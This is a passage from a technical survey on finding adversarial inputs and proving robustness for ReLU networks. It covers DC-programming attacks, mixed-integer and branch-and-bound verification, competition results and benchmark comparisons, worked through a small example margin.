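The table lists four conditions from weakest to strongest. An input that meets one also meets all the conditions above it.

| Kind of point | Condition | Inputs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | g and h share at least one subgradient | −1, 0 and 0.8 |
| d-stationary | every subgradient of h is also a subgradient of g | −1 and 0.8 |
| Local minimum | no nearby input in the ball has a lower margin | −1 and 0.8 |
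| Global minimum | no input in the ball has a lower margin | 0.8 |

A point is d-stationary if no direction into the ball gives a first-order decrease in the margin. This matches the condition in the table because the slope of a convex function in a direction d is the largest value of s · d over its subgradients s. The margin's slope is the slope of g minus the slope of h, so if h has a subgradient that g lacks, h rises faster than g in some direction and the margin falls in that direction.

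Feng and Yuan (2026), in *A Perturbed DCA for Computing d-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth DC Programs*, restate an earlier result that every d-stationary point is a local minimum if h is piecewise linear. Being d-stationary and being a local minimum are therefore equivalent for ReLU margins, but they can differ when the activations are curved. For example, −x² has slope zero at x = 0, so that point is d-stationary, but it is a maximum.

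In the example, the original input x = 0 is critical even though it has the highest margin in the ball, which makes it the worst point the search could return. Both g and h have the subgradient 0 there. If DCA picks it, the gap is zero, and a stopping rule based on the gap would end the search. But h also has the subgradient 1.5 at x = 0, which is not a subgradient of g, so the point is not d-stationary. Choosing s = 1.5 gives a gap of 1.2.

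This cannot happen where h is linear nearby. Suppose that x̄ is critical and that h(x) = h(x̄) + s · (x − x̄) for every x near x̄. Then s is the only subgradient of h at x̄, so it must also be a subgradient of g:

g(x) ≥ g(x̄) + s · (x − x̄).

Subtracting the equation for h gives m(x) ≥ m(x̄), so x̄ is a local minimum. Because the inequality for g holds throughout the ball, x̄ also has the lowest margin in the whole region where h equals this linear function. For x = 0.8, h has slope 1.5 and the region is 0 to 1; for x = −1, h has slope −0.5 and the region is −1 to 0. Each of these inputs therefore has the lowest margin in its half of the ball.

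Pham Dinh and Le Thi prove a more general version that allows kinks in h. They require that, for every input x near x̄, some subgradient y of h at x is also a subgradient of g at x̄. Then h(x̄) ≥ h(x) + y · (x̄ − x) and g(x) ≥ g(x̄) + y · (x − x̄), and adding these inequalities gives m(x) ≥ m(x̄). For a smooth h, Sun and colleagues state that every limit point x̄ of DCA satisfies the stronger condition ∇h(x̄) ∈ ∂g(x̄), where ∂g(x̄) is the set of subgradients of g at x̄. This condition makes x̄ d-stationary.

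A random start has probability zero of landing on a kink of h, but DCA can still move to one. For example, the margin m(x) = x − ReLU(−x) on the interval [−1, 1] falls from right to left. With g(x) = x and h(x) = ReLU(−x), DCA goes from 0.5 straight to the minimum at −1. Adding 2 ReLU(−x) to both parts gives g(x) = |x| and h(x) = 3 ReLU(−x). DCA then goes from 0.5 to 0, where it can choose the subgradient s = 0 again and stay, even though the margin is lower to the left.

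Changing the split can therefore change the critical points but not the d-stationary points, which depend only on the margin. The recursion for deep networks also adds the same sum of ReLUs to both g and h, so it can create extra critical points like this one.

### Reaching d-stationary points

To leave a point such as x = 0, a method has to try the right subgradient of h. Pham Dinh and Le Thi describe a complete form of DCA that picks the subgradient whose subproblem has the lowest minimum. Finding that subgradient is itself a non-convex problem, so in practice they use the simplified form, which accepts any subgradient and is the version usually called DCA.

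Pang, Razaviyayn and Alvarado proposed a more practical method in 2017. Feng and Yuan describe it for the case where h is the maximum of finitely many smooth convex functions, called pieces. At each step, the method finds every piece whose value at x_k is within a tolerance of the largest, solves a subproblem for each with ½‖x − x_k‖² added to the objective, and takes the best result. The tolerance matters because a search can approach a kink without reaching it, and then only one piece is exactly the largest at each step.

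At x = 0 in the example, the method solves two subproblems. The piece with slope 1.5 leads to x = 0.8, and the piece with slope −0.5 leads to x = −0.5. The method chooses 0.8, which has the lower margin even after adding the quadratic term. In a network, many pieces can meet at one input. If 20 neurons with negative weights are at their kinks, a single step can require 2^20 subproblems, or about a million. Selecting pieces at random reduces this number, but Feng and Yuan point out that a method may then reject many candidates before it finds a useful one.

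#### Perturbed DCA

Feng and Yuan avoid the list. Their perturbed DCA moves a small distance α_k from x_k in a random direction and computes the gradient s of h at the new point x̂_k. Since the kinks of h have zero volume, this gradient is unique with probability one. The method then solves a single subproblem, minimising g(x) − s · x + (σ/2)‖x − x̂_k‖² for some σ > 0.

In the example, starting from x = 0 with σ = 1, a small perturbation to the right leads to x = 0.8, and one to the left leads to about −0.5 and then to −1. Each outcome has probability one half, and both end points are d-stationary.

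Feng and Yuan prove that the limit points are d-stationary with probability one, under several assumptions:

- For any value c, the inputs at which the objective is at most c form a bounded set.
- The pieces of h have gradients that do not change too quickly.
- The squares of the distances α_k have a finite sum.
- Each piece that is active at the limit is strictly the largest in some direction from there.
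- Infinitely often, the distance from x_k to the limit is at most a fixed multiple of α_k, unless only one piece is active at the limit.

The last assumption is hard to check because nobody knows the limit in advance. The hybrid version removes it by also drawing the distance uniformly at random between 0 and a fixed maximum. If the candidate does not lower the objective enough, the method takes an ordinary DCA step from x_k with a quadratic term. Each iteration therefore solves at most two subproblems, and the objective never rises. The proof for the hybrid needs only the first and fourth assumptions and pieces with continuous gradients.

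All three hold for a ReLU margin. The ball is bounded, and linear pieces have constant gradients. If a piece equals h throughout a region with an interior, then from any point of the region some direction leads into that interior, where the piece is strictly the largest. Functions that touch h only at a kink have no such direction, but they can be left out of the list because the algorithm never uses the list. Since d-stationary points are local minima here, every limit point of the hybrid method is, with probability one, a local minimum of the margin in the ball.

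Most of the extra computation comes from the quadratic term, which turns each linear program into a convex quadratic program, and from occasionally solving a second subproblem. Feng and Yuan tested the method on sparse regression and clustering, so how well it works as an attack is an open question.

The paper also compares perturbed DCA with DCA on ½x² − max(−x, 0), starting from x = 1.5. In that run, DCA reaches the critical point x = 0 and stays there, while perturbed DCA finds the minimum at x = −1. The result depends on which subgradient DCA uses at the kink, since it would also leave x = 0 with the subgradient −1.

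#### RA-DCA

*RA-DCA* (Niu, 2026) again uses a list of the nearly largest pieces but solves only one DCA subproblem per iteration. At a d-stationary point where g is differentiable, the gradient of every active piece must equal the gradient of g. RA-DCA therefore measures the difference between each listed piece's gradient and ∇g(x_k), using random projections to reduce the vectors' dimension. If the largest projected difference exceeds a threshold, the method uses the corresponding piece's gradient as s. Otherwise it solves a small linear program to find a weighted average of the listed gradients.

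Niu proves that, with probability one, every limit point is d-stationary, but the theorem requires g to be differentiable with a gradient that does not change too quickly. A ReLU margin on a box fails this condition. In the example, g has a kink at 0.8 and becomes infinite beyond −1, so it has no gradient at either local minimum. To use the theorem, an attacker would have to smooth g and replace the box with a smooth penalty, and the guarantee would then apply to the altered problem.

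The theorem also requires the tolerances for the list to have a finite sum, but not to shrink so fast that the list permanently misses a piece active at the limit. When all the gradients are already available, Niu recommends comparing them in full, because random projections then usually save no computation. Projections are more useful when h is a sum of maxima, as it is for a network with one hidden layer, since each weighted ReLU is the larger of a linear function and zero. An exact check would have to cover every combination of pieces, the same million cases for 20 neurons at their kinks. Niu therefore uses a greedy search for such problems and presents the results as experiments that the theorem does not cover.

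These methods fix the failure from x = 0, but they can still fail from x = −0.2 because x = −1 is a local minimum. The hybrid method can leave x = −1 if a perturbation moves it past zero, but that perturbation must be larger than 1, the radius of the ball.

### The claim of global optimality

Maurya and colleagues make a much stronger claim, writing that for attacks on networks with one hidden layer, DC programming methods "are proved to converge to the global minima". They also write that DCA and CCP are "globally convergent" and conclude that these methods find the optimal perturbation.

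The example margin contradicts this. It comes from a network with one hidden layer, and the run from x = −0.2 stops at a margin of 0.5, although x = 0.8 has a margin of −0.2. The networks in the theorem have no biases, but the claim also fails without them. One counterexample is the margin −1.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) on a ball of radius 1 around x₀ = −0.1. Starting from x₀, DCA moves to x = −1.1 and stays there with a margin of −0.55, although the margin at x = 0.9 is −1.35. The network already misclassifies x₀, but the theorem does not exclude such inputs.

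The claim also conflicts with Pham Dinh and Le Thi's 1997 statement that DCA cannot guarantee a global solution because it is a local method. They left open which splits and starting points would ensure a global solution.

The error probably comes from the phrase "globally convergent". *A Globally Convergent Algorithm for Neural Network Parameter Optimization* defines global convergence as convergence from any starting point, and states that it does not mean convergence to global minima. DCA is globally convergent in this sense on the example, because every run ends at a critical point, but only one of the three critical points is the global minimum.

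Some special cases have global guarantees. If h is zero or linear, the margin is convex, and DCA finds its minimum in one step. Maurya and colleagues mention this case, which arises with ReLU when no neuron has a negative weight in the margin. Pham Dinh and Le Thi cite their own result for minimising a non-convex quadratic function over a Euclidean ball, where DCA reaches a global solution after at most 2q + 2 restarts. Here q is the number of distinct negative eigenvalues of the quadratic's matrix. The proof relies on the structure of that problem and does not carry over to ReLU margins.

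Even though the claim is false, DCA can still be used for adversarial training, since a local attack can find useful training examples. But the perturbations it finds may not be the worst ones in the ball, so a network that withstands them may still be vulnerable to others.

### Why the split gives no cheap proof of robustness

DCA minimises an upper bound on the margin, but a proof of robustness needs a positive lower bound over the whole ball. One way to get a lower bound from the split is to replace g, instead of h, with a linear function. For any subgradient t of g at x̄,

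m(x) ≥ g(x̄) + t · (x − x̄) − h(x).

The right-hand side is concave, because it is a linear function minus a convex one. Along any line segment, a concave function is lowest at one of the ends, so over a box it has a minimum at a corner. Which corner that is depends on h, and a box with d coordinates has 2^d corners, or about 10^236 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

The example has only two corners, so the bound is easy to compute. With x̄ = 0 and t = 0, the bound is 1 − h(x), which equals 0.5 at x = −1 and −0.5 at x = 1. The best choice is x̄ = 0.8 with t = 0.5, which gives −0.4 at both corners. The true minimum is −0.2, so even the best linear replacement for g leaves a gap of 0.2.

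Replacing h with a linear upper bound avoids the search over corners. In the example, replacing each ReLU in h with the chord over its range of inputs gives the upper bound 1 + 0.5x. Then g(x) − (1 + 0.5x) is a convex lower bound on the margin, and its minimum is again −0.4. Incomplete verifiers use such relaxations, which take little compute but can fail to verify a robust network. If the example margin were 0.3 higher everywhere, its true minimum would be 0.1 and the network would be robust, but the minimum of the lower bound would still be negative, at −0.1.

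The split can also give the exact lowest margin in the ball if one solves a subproblem for every linear piece of h. Pham Dinh and Le Thi show that, because h is the maximum of its pieces, this margin is the lowest of the subproblem minima. In the example, these minima are 0.5 for the piece with slope −0.5 and −0.2 for the piece with slope 1.5. DCA solves only the subproblems for the pieces it reaches, so it can miss the second minimum. Solving them all would determine whether the network is robust, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

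## Exact search with mixed-integer programming

DCA can miss the best adversarial input because it visits only some of the linear pieces of h. An exact search must account for all of them, which mixed-integer programming does by giving each ReLU a binary variable. Branch and bound then rules out groups of activation patterns at once.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Let a be a neuron's input and y its output. Suppose that a stays between l and u for every input in the perturbation ball, with l negative and u positive, and let δ be a variable that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = ReLU(a) with four linear inequalities:

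- y ≥ a
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The first then requires a ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The fourth becomes y ≤ a − l and has no effect, because a is never below l.

If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ a, so y = a. The second then requires a ≥ 0, which means the neuron is active. The third becomes y ≤ u and has no effect, because a is never above u.

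This is a big-M encoding, where M traditionally denotes a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here the constants are −l and u. In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) derive the same encoding from the complementarity condition yv = 0, where v = y − a. The binary variable determines whether y or v must be zero.

Minimising the margin over a box-shaped ball, with these inequalities for every neuron, is a mixed-integer linear program. Fischetti and Jo point out that the network's input determines all the other variables, except δ for a neuron whose own input is zero. Any network input in the ball therefore gives a feasible solution, so the solver can start from the result of a gradient attack or of DCA.

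### A lower bound from the relaxation

Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, called the relaxation. It still allows every true state of the network, along with many false ones, so its minimum is a lower bound on the margin. For a given a, the two upper limits on y meet at δ = (a − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the chord of the ReLU between l and u, so the relaxation allows any point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and this chord.

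In the example margin, the first two neurons have inputs x and −x, which both range from −1 to 1. Their chords give y₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Both neurons have negative weights in the margin, so the linear program raises y₁ and y₂ to these limits. The third neuron has a positive weight, so the program lowers y₃ to its correct value, ReLU(x − 0.8). The relaxed margin is

1 − 0.75(1 + x) − 0.25(1 − x) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) = −0.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8).

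Its minimum is −0.4, at x = 0.8. Replacing h with its chords gives the same bound. This also shows that in a network with one hidden layer, only the neurons in h need binary variables.

The solution has y₁ = 0.9 and y₂ = 0.1, although the correct values at x = 0.8 are 0.8 and 0. But x = 0.8 is still a valid input, and a forward pass gives its true margin, −0.2. This input becomes the incumbent, the best solution found so far. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also looks for adversarial inputs by running the network on the inputs that minimise its lower bounds.

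### Branch and bound

The lowest margin in the example now lies between −0.4 and −0.2. Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem on a binary variable. Setting δ₁ = 1 restricts the inputs to x ≥ 0, and setting δ₁ = 0 restricts them to x ≤ 0. Either choice also determines the state of the second neuron, whose input is −x.

| Part of the ball | Relaxed margin | Minimum | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
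| x ≥ 0 | 1 − 1.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −0.2 | x = 0.8 |
| x ≤ 0 | 1 + 0.5x | 0.5 | x = −1 |

The relaxed margin now equals the true margin in both parts. The minimum margin is 0.5 in the left part and −0.2 in the right part. The incumbent's margin is already −0.2, so neither part contains a better input. After solving three linear programs, the search returns x = 0.8 and proves that no input in the ball has a lower margin.

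The solver has to update its bounds after the split to finish quickly. If it kept the old range for the second neuron, the relaxation on the right part would still allow y₂ up to (1 − x)/2. The relaxation's minimum would then be −0.25, and the solver would have to split again.

An attacker who needs only one adversarial input could stop before the first split, since x = 0.8 already has a negative margin. Splitting matters more for proofs of robustness. If the margin in the example were 0.3 higher everywhere, the first relaxation could not prove robustness, but the split would, because the minima after it would be 0.1 and 0.8, both positive.

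Larger problems follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a part of the search and solve its relaxation.
2. Run the network on the solution's input, and update the incumbent if the margin is lower.
3. Discard the part if its bound is at least as high as the incumbent's margin.
4. Otherwise, split it on a neuron whose state is still open, and return to the first step.

The linear program for a part with no open neurons is exact, so the search always ends. If n neurons are open at the start, the search may have to examine 2^n such parts, which is consistent with the problem's NP-completeness.

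### Tightening the bounds

A neuron needs no binary variable if the bounds on its input show that it cannot switch. If u ≤ 0, its output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, its output always equals its input. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable. Tighter bounds therefore remove binary variables and shrink the triangles of the remaining neurons.

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute bounds. For an upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest possible value of the corresponding neuron in the previous layer, and each negative weight by the smallest. The result can be loose because two neurons may be unable to reach their extremes at the same input. For example, if a second-layer neuron has input ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5, with x between −1 and 1, each ReLU can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5. The relaxation gives a tighter bound of −0.5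 because the two chords, (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. This proves that the neuron is always inactive.

Solving two linear programs for every neuron takes much longer than interval arithmetic. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use linear programs only for neurons that interval arithmetic has not shown to be stable. When the input region is a box, interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds for first-layer neurons, because the input coordinates vary independently.

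On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, their full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Using linear programs for every neuron from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all possible images instead of over the ball raised it to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Replacing both −l and u with the larger of the two raised it to about 4,600 seconds.

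The third neuron of the example shows how much a single constant can loosen the relaxation. Its input ranges from −1.8 to 0.2. When the input is 0, the correct output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.18 with separate constants and up to 0.9 with 1.8 for both. In a deep network, such an error also loosens the bounds on every later layer.

### From 70 neurons to 100,000

Fischetti and Jo tested the encoding in 2017 on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used the distance form, measuring distance as the sum of all pixel changes, and required the network to predict a chosen wrong digit with a score at least 20 per cent above every other score. They solved 100 instances per network on a four-core notebook using CPLEX, a commercial solver, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance.

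| Hidden ReLUs | Solved, solver's own bounds | Mean time | Solved, tightened bounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

The mean times count an unsolved instance as 300 seconds and leave out the time for tightening. To tighten a neuron's bounds, Fischetti and Jo solve a smaller mixed-integer program that contains only the earlier layers. If that program runs out of time, they use the solver's current bound, which is still valid. They tighten the bounds once per network and reuse them for every image, but tightening still took an hour or more for networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons.

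Soon afterwards, Tjeng and colleagues handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs. Their bounds apply to one small perturbation ball at a time, which makes most neurons stable. Fischetti and Jo placed no limit on the pixel changes, so their bounds had to hold for every possible image. The table shows results for pixel changes of up to 0.1 on handwritten digits.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable, on average | Mean time |
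|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that PGD finds. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the search took almost 40 times as long on the one with more unstable neurons. The slowest network in the table has only 500 neurons, and its bounds never ruled out a rival class.

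For the network with 107,496 ReLUs, which classifies colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the solver took an average of 15 seconds per image and reached its 1,200-second limit on 0.31 per cent of the images. But this network misclassifies 73 per cent of the unaltered test images. The training that made it easy to verify also made it inaccurate, so the result does not show that exact search can handle an accurate network of the same size.

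For two of the digit networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined for every test image whether an allowed change could cause a misclassification. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, one of these networks misclassified, or could be made to misclassify, 48.98 per cent of the images, while PGD had found only 39.22 per cent.

### Branch-and-bound verifiers

General-purpose solvers treat the network as an arbitrary list of inequalities. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use its layered structure to compute bounds without a linear programming solver. They bound each ReLU with one line above it and one below it, then substitute these bounds backwards through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin that is linear in x. If x is restricted to a box, the signs of the coefficients determine which corner minimises this bound. The computation is mostly matrix products, so a GPU can process thousands of subproblems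 at once.

In the example, the lines above the first two neurons are their chords. Below the third neuron, any line α(x − 0.8) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The result is

m(x) ≥ −0.5x + 4α(x − 0.8).

The bound is −0.5 with α = 0 and −6.7 with α = 1. The best choice, α = 1/8, gives −0.4, the same bound as the linear program. The α in the verifier's name refers to improving these slopes by gradient ascent. The β refers to extra multipliers that make the bound account for neuron states fixed by earlier splits.

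*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that this approach also has the advantage of working for any activation with a suitable bounding function, whereas the mixed-integer encoding requires a piecewise linear network.

#### Tighter relaxations

The triangle is the best possible relaxation for a single neuron if only the range of its input is known, but more information about the input can tighten it. For example, the neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) may have coordinates that both range from −1 to 1. Its chord then allows y = 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the correct output is 0. Adding the inequalities y ≤ 1 + x₁ and y ≤ 1 + x₂ removes this error.

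The 2019 paper suggests constraining groups of ReLUs together. In the example, the inequalities

y₁ ≤ (4 + 4x + 5y₃)/9 and y₂ ≤ (4 − 5x + 5y₃)/9

hold at every input in the ball. Adding them to the relaxation raises its minimum from −0.4 to −0.2, so the solver can prove that x = 0.8 is optimal without splitting. Such inequalities are called cutting planes. A large network has far too many of them to include them all, so a verifier has to select the useful ones.

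#### Competition results

α,β-CROWN combines fast bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes, and it still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. It has won the annual verification contest every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, and it won again in 2026. Clip-and-Verify, which its developers added in 2025, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the search that cannot contain a violation. They report that it reduced problem size and running time by more than half on a task from control theory, the verification of Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

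*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for the contest. The main track had 16 sets of problems, each worth up to 100 points. The table shows the three leading tools.

| Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 2,575 |
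| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,055 | 1,382 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,018 | 1,074 | 2,092 |

Kaulen and colleagues write that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds on GPUs. Many of the problems are small, so the totals need careful interpretation. One set has 1,080 problems on networks with 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs. Another encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much like the NP-completeness proof, to check whether the tools give correct answers. The main track also includes image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters and thousands of inputs.

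### An attack that searches activation patterns

Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide and shallow search. This suits proofs, but a search may find an adversarial input only after fixing the states of many neurons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, changed the search order to go deep quickly. Their BaB-Attack starts with PGD and keeps a pool of inputs whose margins are small but still positive. It then runs two searches in parallel.

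The first search starts with the whole ball. In each round, it splits each remaining part into 256 smaller ones by branching on eight more neurons. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound for each, and the attack discards those with positive bounds. It keeps a random selection of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising parts. To reduce the solver's work, the attack also fixes any neuron that has the same state in every near miss.

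The second search tries to improve a single near miss. It fixes each neuron at its state for that input, except for neurons whose states differ across the pool, and uses the solver to find the best setting of those. If the solution is still not adversarial, the search adds it to the pool.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on "hard instances", images that α,β-CROWN could not prove robust but on which other attacks had failed. Those attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They compared BaB-Attack with Gurobi, which solved the full mixed-integer program using the same tight bounds. Both methods had an hour per image and eight processor cores, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU.

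| Network | Hard instances | Found by Gurobi | Mean time | Found by BaB-Attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| Digits B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| Photographs C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| Photographs D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| Photographs E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| Photographs F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

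In total, BaB-Attack found adversarial inputs for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, and Gurobi for 56. Square, the best of six attacks that search the input space directly, found seven. The mean times cover only successful runs, so they are not strictly comparable where BaB-Attack and Gurobi solved different numbers of images.

These results show that strong gradient attacks miss some adversarial inputs, but not how many. BaB-Attack failed on 97 per cent of the hard instances, and these failures don't prove robustness because its downward search discards parts of the search space that might contain an adversarial input. Zhang and colleagues note that backtracking would make the search complete, but would usually require an infeasible amount of time and memory.

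Most of the gain on network B came from the upward search. The basic downward search found 6 adversarial inputs on its own. Fixing the neurons on which the pool agrees raised this to 10, while adding the upward search instead raised it to 31. Near misses from a local method are therefore useful, and those from DCA could join the pool just as those from PGD do.

BaB-Attack takes minutes, while gradient attacks take seconds, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images on which faster attacks fail. They designed it for networks that current verifiers can handle, which excludes large vision models.

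### What an exact answer requires

An exact answer depends first on valid bounds. Bounds that are too wide only slow the search, but if u is too low or l is too high, the encoding silently removes inputs from the ball. Suppose u = 0.5 for the first neuron of the example, although its input can reach 1. Because y₁ must be at least x and at most 0.5, the encoding excludes every x above 0.5. All the adversarial inputs lie between 2/3 and 0.88, so the solver would report a minimum margin of 0.25 and wrongly declare the network robust.

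Solver tolerances can also make an answer wrong, because solvers accept binary variables that are only very close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and u = 1,000, an inactive neuron can have δ = 10⁻⁵ and an output of 0.01 instead of 0. Tight bounds reduce this error by making constants such as u smaller. A forward pass detects a false adversarial input but not a false proof of robustness.

Even a forward pass can give different results on different machines. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more inputs counted as violations, and these contradicted some tools' results that a property held. The number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which relies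 on sampling and is not presented as rigorous. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule. A contradicted proof may still be correct, since an input within the tolerance may satisfy the property in exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

The search also needs enough time to finish. If it stops early, it still provides an incumbent and a lower bound, which is the smallest bound among the parts it has not yet discarded or solved. The true minimum lies between this bound and the incumbent's margin. There are three possible results:

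- If the incumbent's margin is negative, the network is vulnerable, and only the size of the worst violation remains unknown.
- If the lower bound is positive, the network is robust on the ball, even if the exact minimum is unknown.
- If the bound is zero or negative and the incumbent's margin is not negative, the search has not settled whether the network is robust.

If the search in the example stopped before the first split, it would return an adversarial input at x = 0.8 and a guarantee that no margin in the ball is below −0.4. For Fischetti and Jo's largest network, the average gap between the best distance found and the lower bound after 300 seconds was 11.4 per cent with tightened bounds and 71.8 per cent without them.

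When the search times out on some images, it also gives only a range for the share of a test set that is misclassified or vulnerable. For the small convolutional network with adversarial training, Tjeng and colleagues found a range of 4.21 to 7.21 per cent. For the network with one hidden layer, the range was 14.36 to 30.81 per cent. An incomplete verifier designed for that network's training method had already proved 372 of the timed-out images robust, so running a faster method alongside the exact search can settle some of the cases that time out.

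## Measured comparisons with exact search and gradient attacks

A DCA step takes far more computation than a PGD step, and unlike exact search, DCA cannot prove that a network is robust. Whether an attacker should use DCA depends on how many adversarial inputs it finds in a given time. Few experiments measure this directly. The most detailed comparison of DC programming with both PGD and exact search uses other optimisation tasks, and only part of it applies to attacks.

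### Experiments on adversarial inputs

The direct evidence comes from a January 2024 paper in the *Journal of Global Optimization* by Awasthi, Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong. They report in the abstract that their experiments demonstrate that DCA is effective for computing adversarial attacks and for approximately optimising complex functions, but they give no success rates, running times or competing methods there. This supports the claim that DCA works as an attack, but does not establish that it finds more adversarial inputs than PGD or finds them sooner than exact search.

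Researchers have compared gradient attacks with two other attacks that, like DCA, solve optimisation problems built from the network's weights. One is Croce and Hein's region-by-region attack. They argue that defences aimed at a network's functional properties affect this attack less because it relies on the geometry of the linear regions. DCA may share this advantage, since its upper bound on the margin holds even where the gradient is uninformative. But DCA moves between regions differently, so Croce and Hein's success against the Carlini–Wagner attack does not measure DCA's performance.

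The other attack uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, developed it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and compared it with PGD on handwritten digits. They start from a guarantee that, for some factor γ of at least 1, the search either finds an adversarial input within distance γε or proves that none exists within ε. They achieve γ = 1 for linear classifiers, but for classifiers based on quadratic polynomials, their γ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of input coordinates. If γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the search may return an input at distance 0.2, which is too far for an attacker limited to 0.1.

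### DCEmbed's score

Sreekumar and colleagues tested their method, DCEmbed, on three optimisation problems that include a trained network, none of which is an adversarial attack. DCEmbed combines the reduced formulation of the network's split with penalty CCP. The exact methods they compared it with were Gurobi ML, a package that encodes trained networks for the Gurobi solver, and the big-M encoding with bounds tightened by optimisation. They ran PGD only on the first problem, because the other two include yes-or-no decisions, which PGD cannot handle directly.

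They scored each run by its normalised primal integral (NPI), which rewards finding good solutions early:

NPI = (100/T) ∫₀ᵀ (J_best(t) − J_ref) / (J_0 − J_ref) dt.

Here T is the time limit, J_0 is the objective value at the start, J_best(t) is the best value among feasible solutions found by time t, and J_ref is the best value known for the problem. The fraction is the share of the possible improvement still missing at time t, and the NPI is its average over the whole run, as a percentage. A run that never improves on its start scores 100 per cent, and a run that finds the best known solution immediately scores 0.

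For example, suppose a search on the example margin has ten seconds and starts at x = 0, where the margin is 1. The best value is −0.2, so the possible improvement is 1.2. If the search reaches a margin of 0.4 after one second and −0.2 after four, all of the improvement is missing for the first second and half of it for the next three. The NPI is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/10, or 25 per cent.

The NPI can rank attacks wrongly because it ignores the sign of the margin. Suppose one search moves immediately to x = 0.66 and stays there with a margin of 0.01. Its NPI is 17.5 per cent, although it never finds an adversarial input. Another search stays at x = 0 for a second, then moves to x ≈ 0.673 and remains there with a margin of −0.01. It succeeds, but its NPI is higher, at about 24 per cent.

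### DCEmbed's results

| Task | DCEmbed | PGD | Gurobi ML | Big-M, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programs, width 64, depth 3 | 0.72% | 7.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Water treatment, 800 samples | 22.6% | – | 100% | 97.4% |
| Stochastic programming, 4,913 scenarios | 0.423% | – | about 2.0% | about 3.7% |

The quadratic programs have 150 variables, divided into 30 blocks of five. The variables must satisfy linear constraints, and the output of one trained network must be at most zero on every block. The solver must therefore represent 30 copies of the network, each with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 5,760 ReLUs in total. Sreekumar and colleagues ran three trials with new problems and newly trained networks, and gave every method the same starting point. At this size, neither exact method improved on the starting point.

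DCEmbed's lead over PGD shrank as the networks grew. PGD scored best at the largest width (256 neurons per layer) and slightly better than DCEmbed at the largest depth (six layers). At width 256, each DCEmbed subproblem has 23,040 variables for neurons alone, while a PGD step still takes one forward and one backward pass through each copy.

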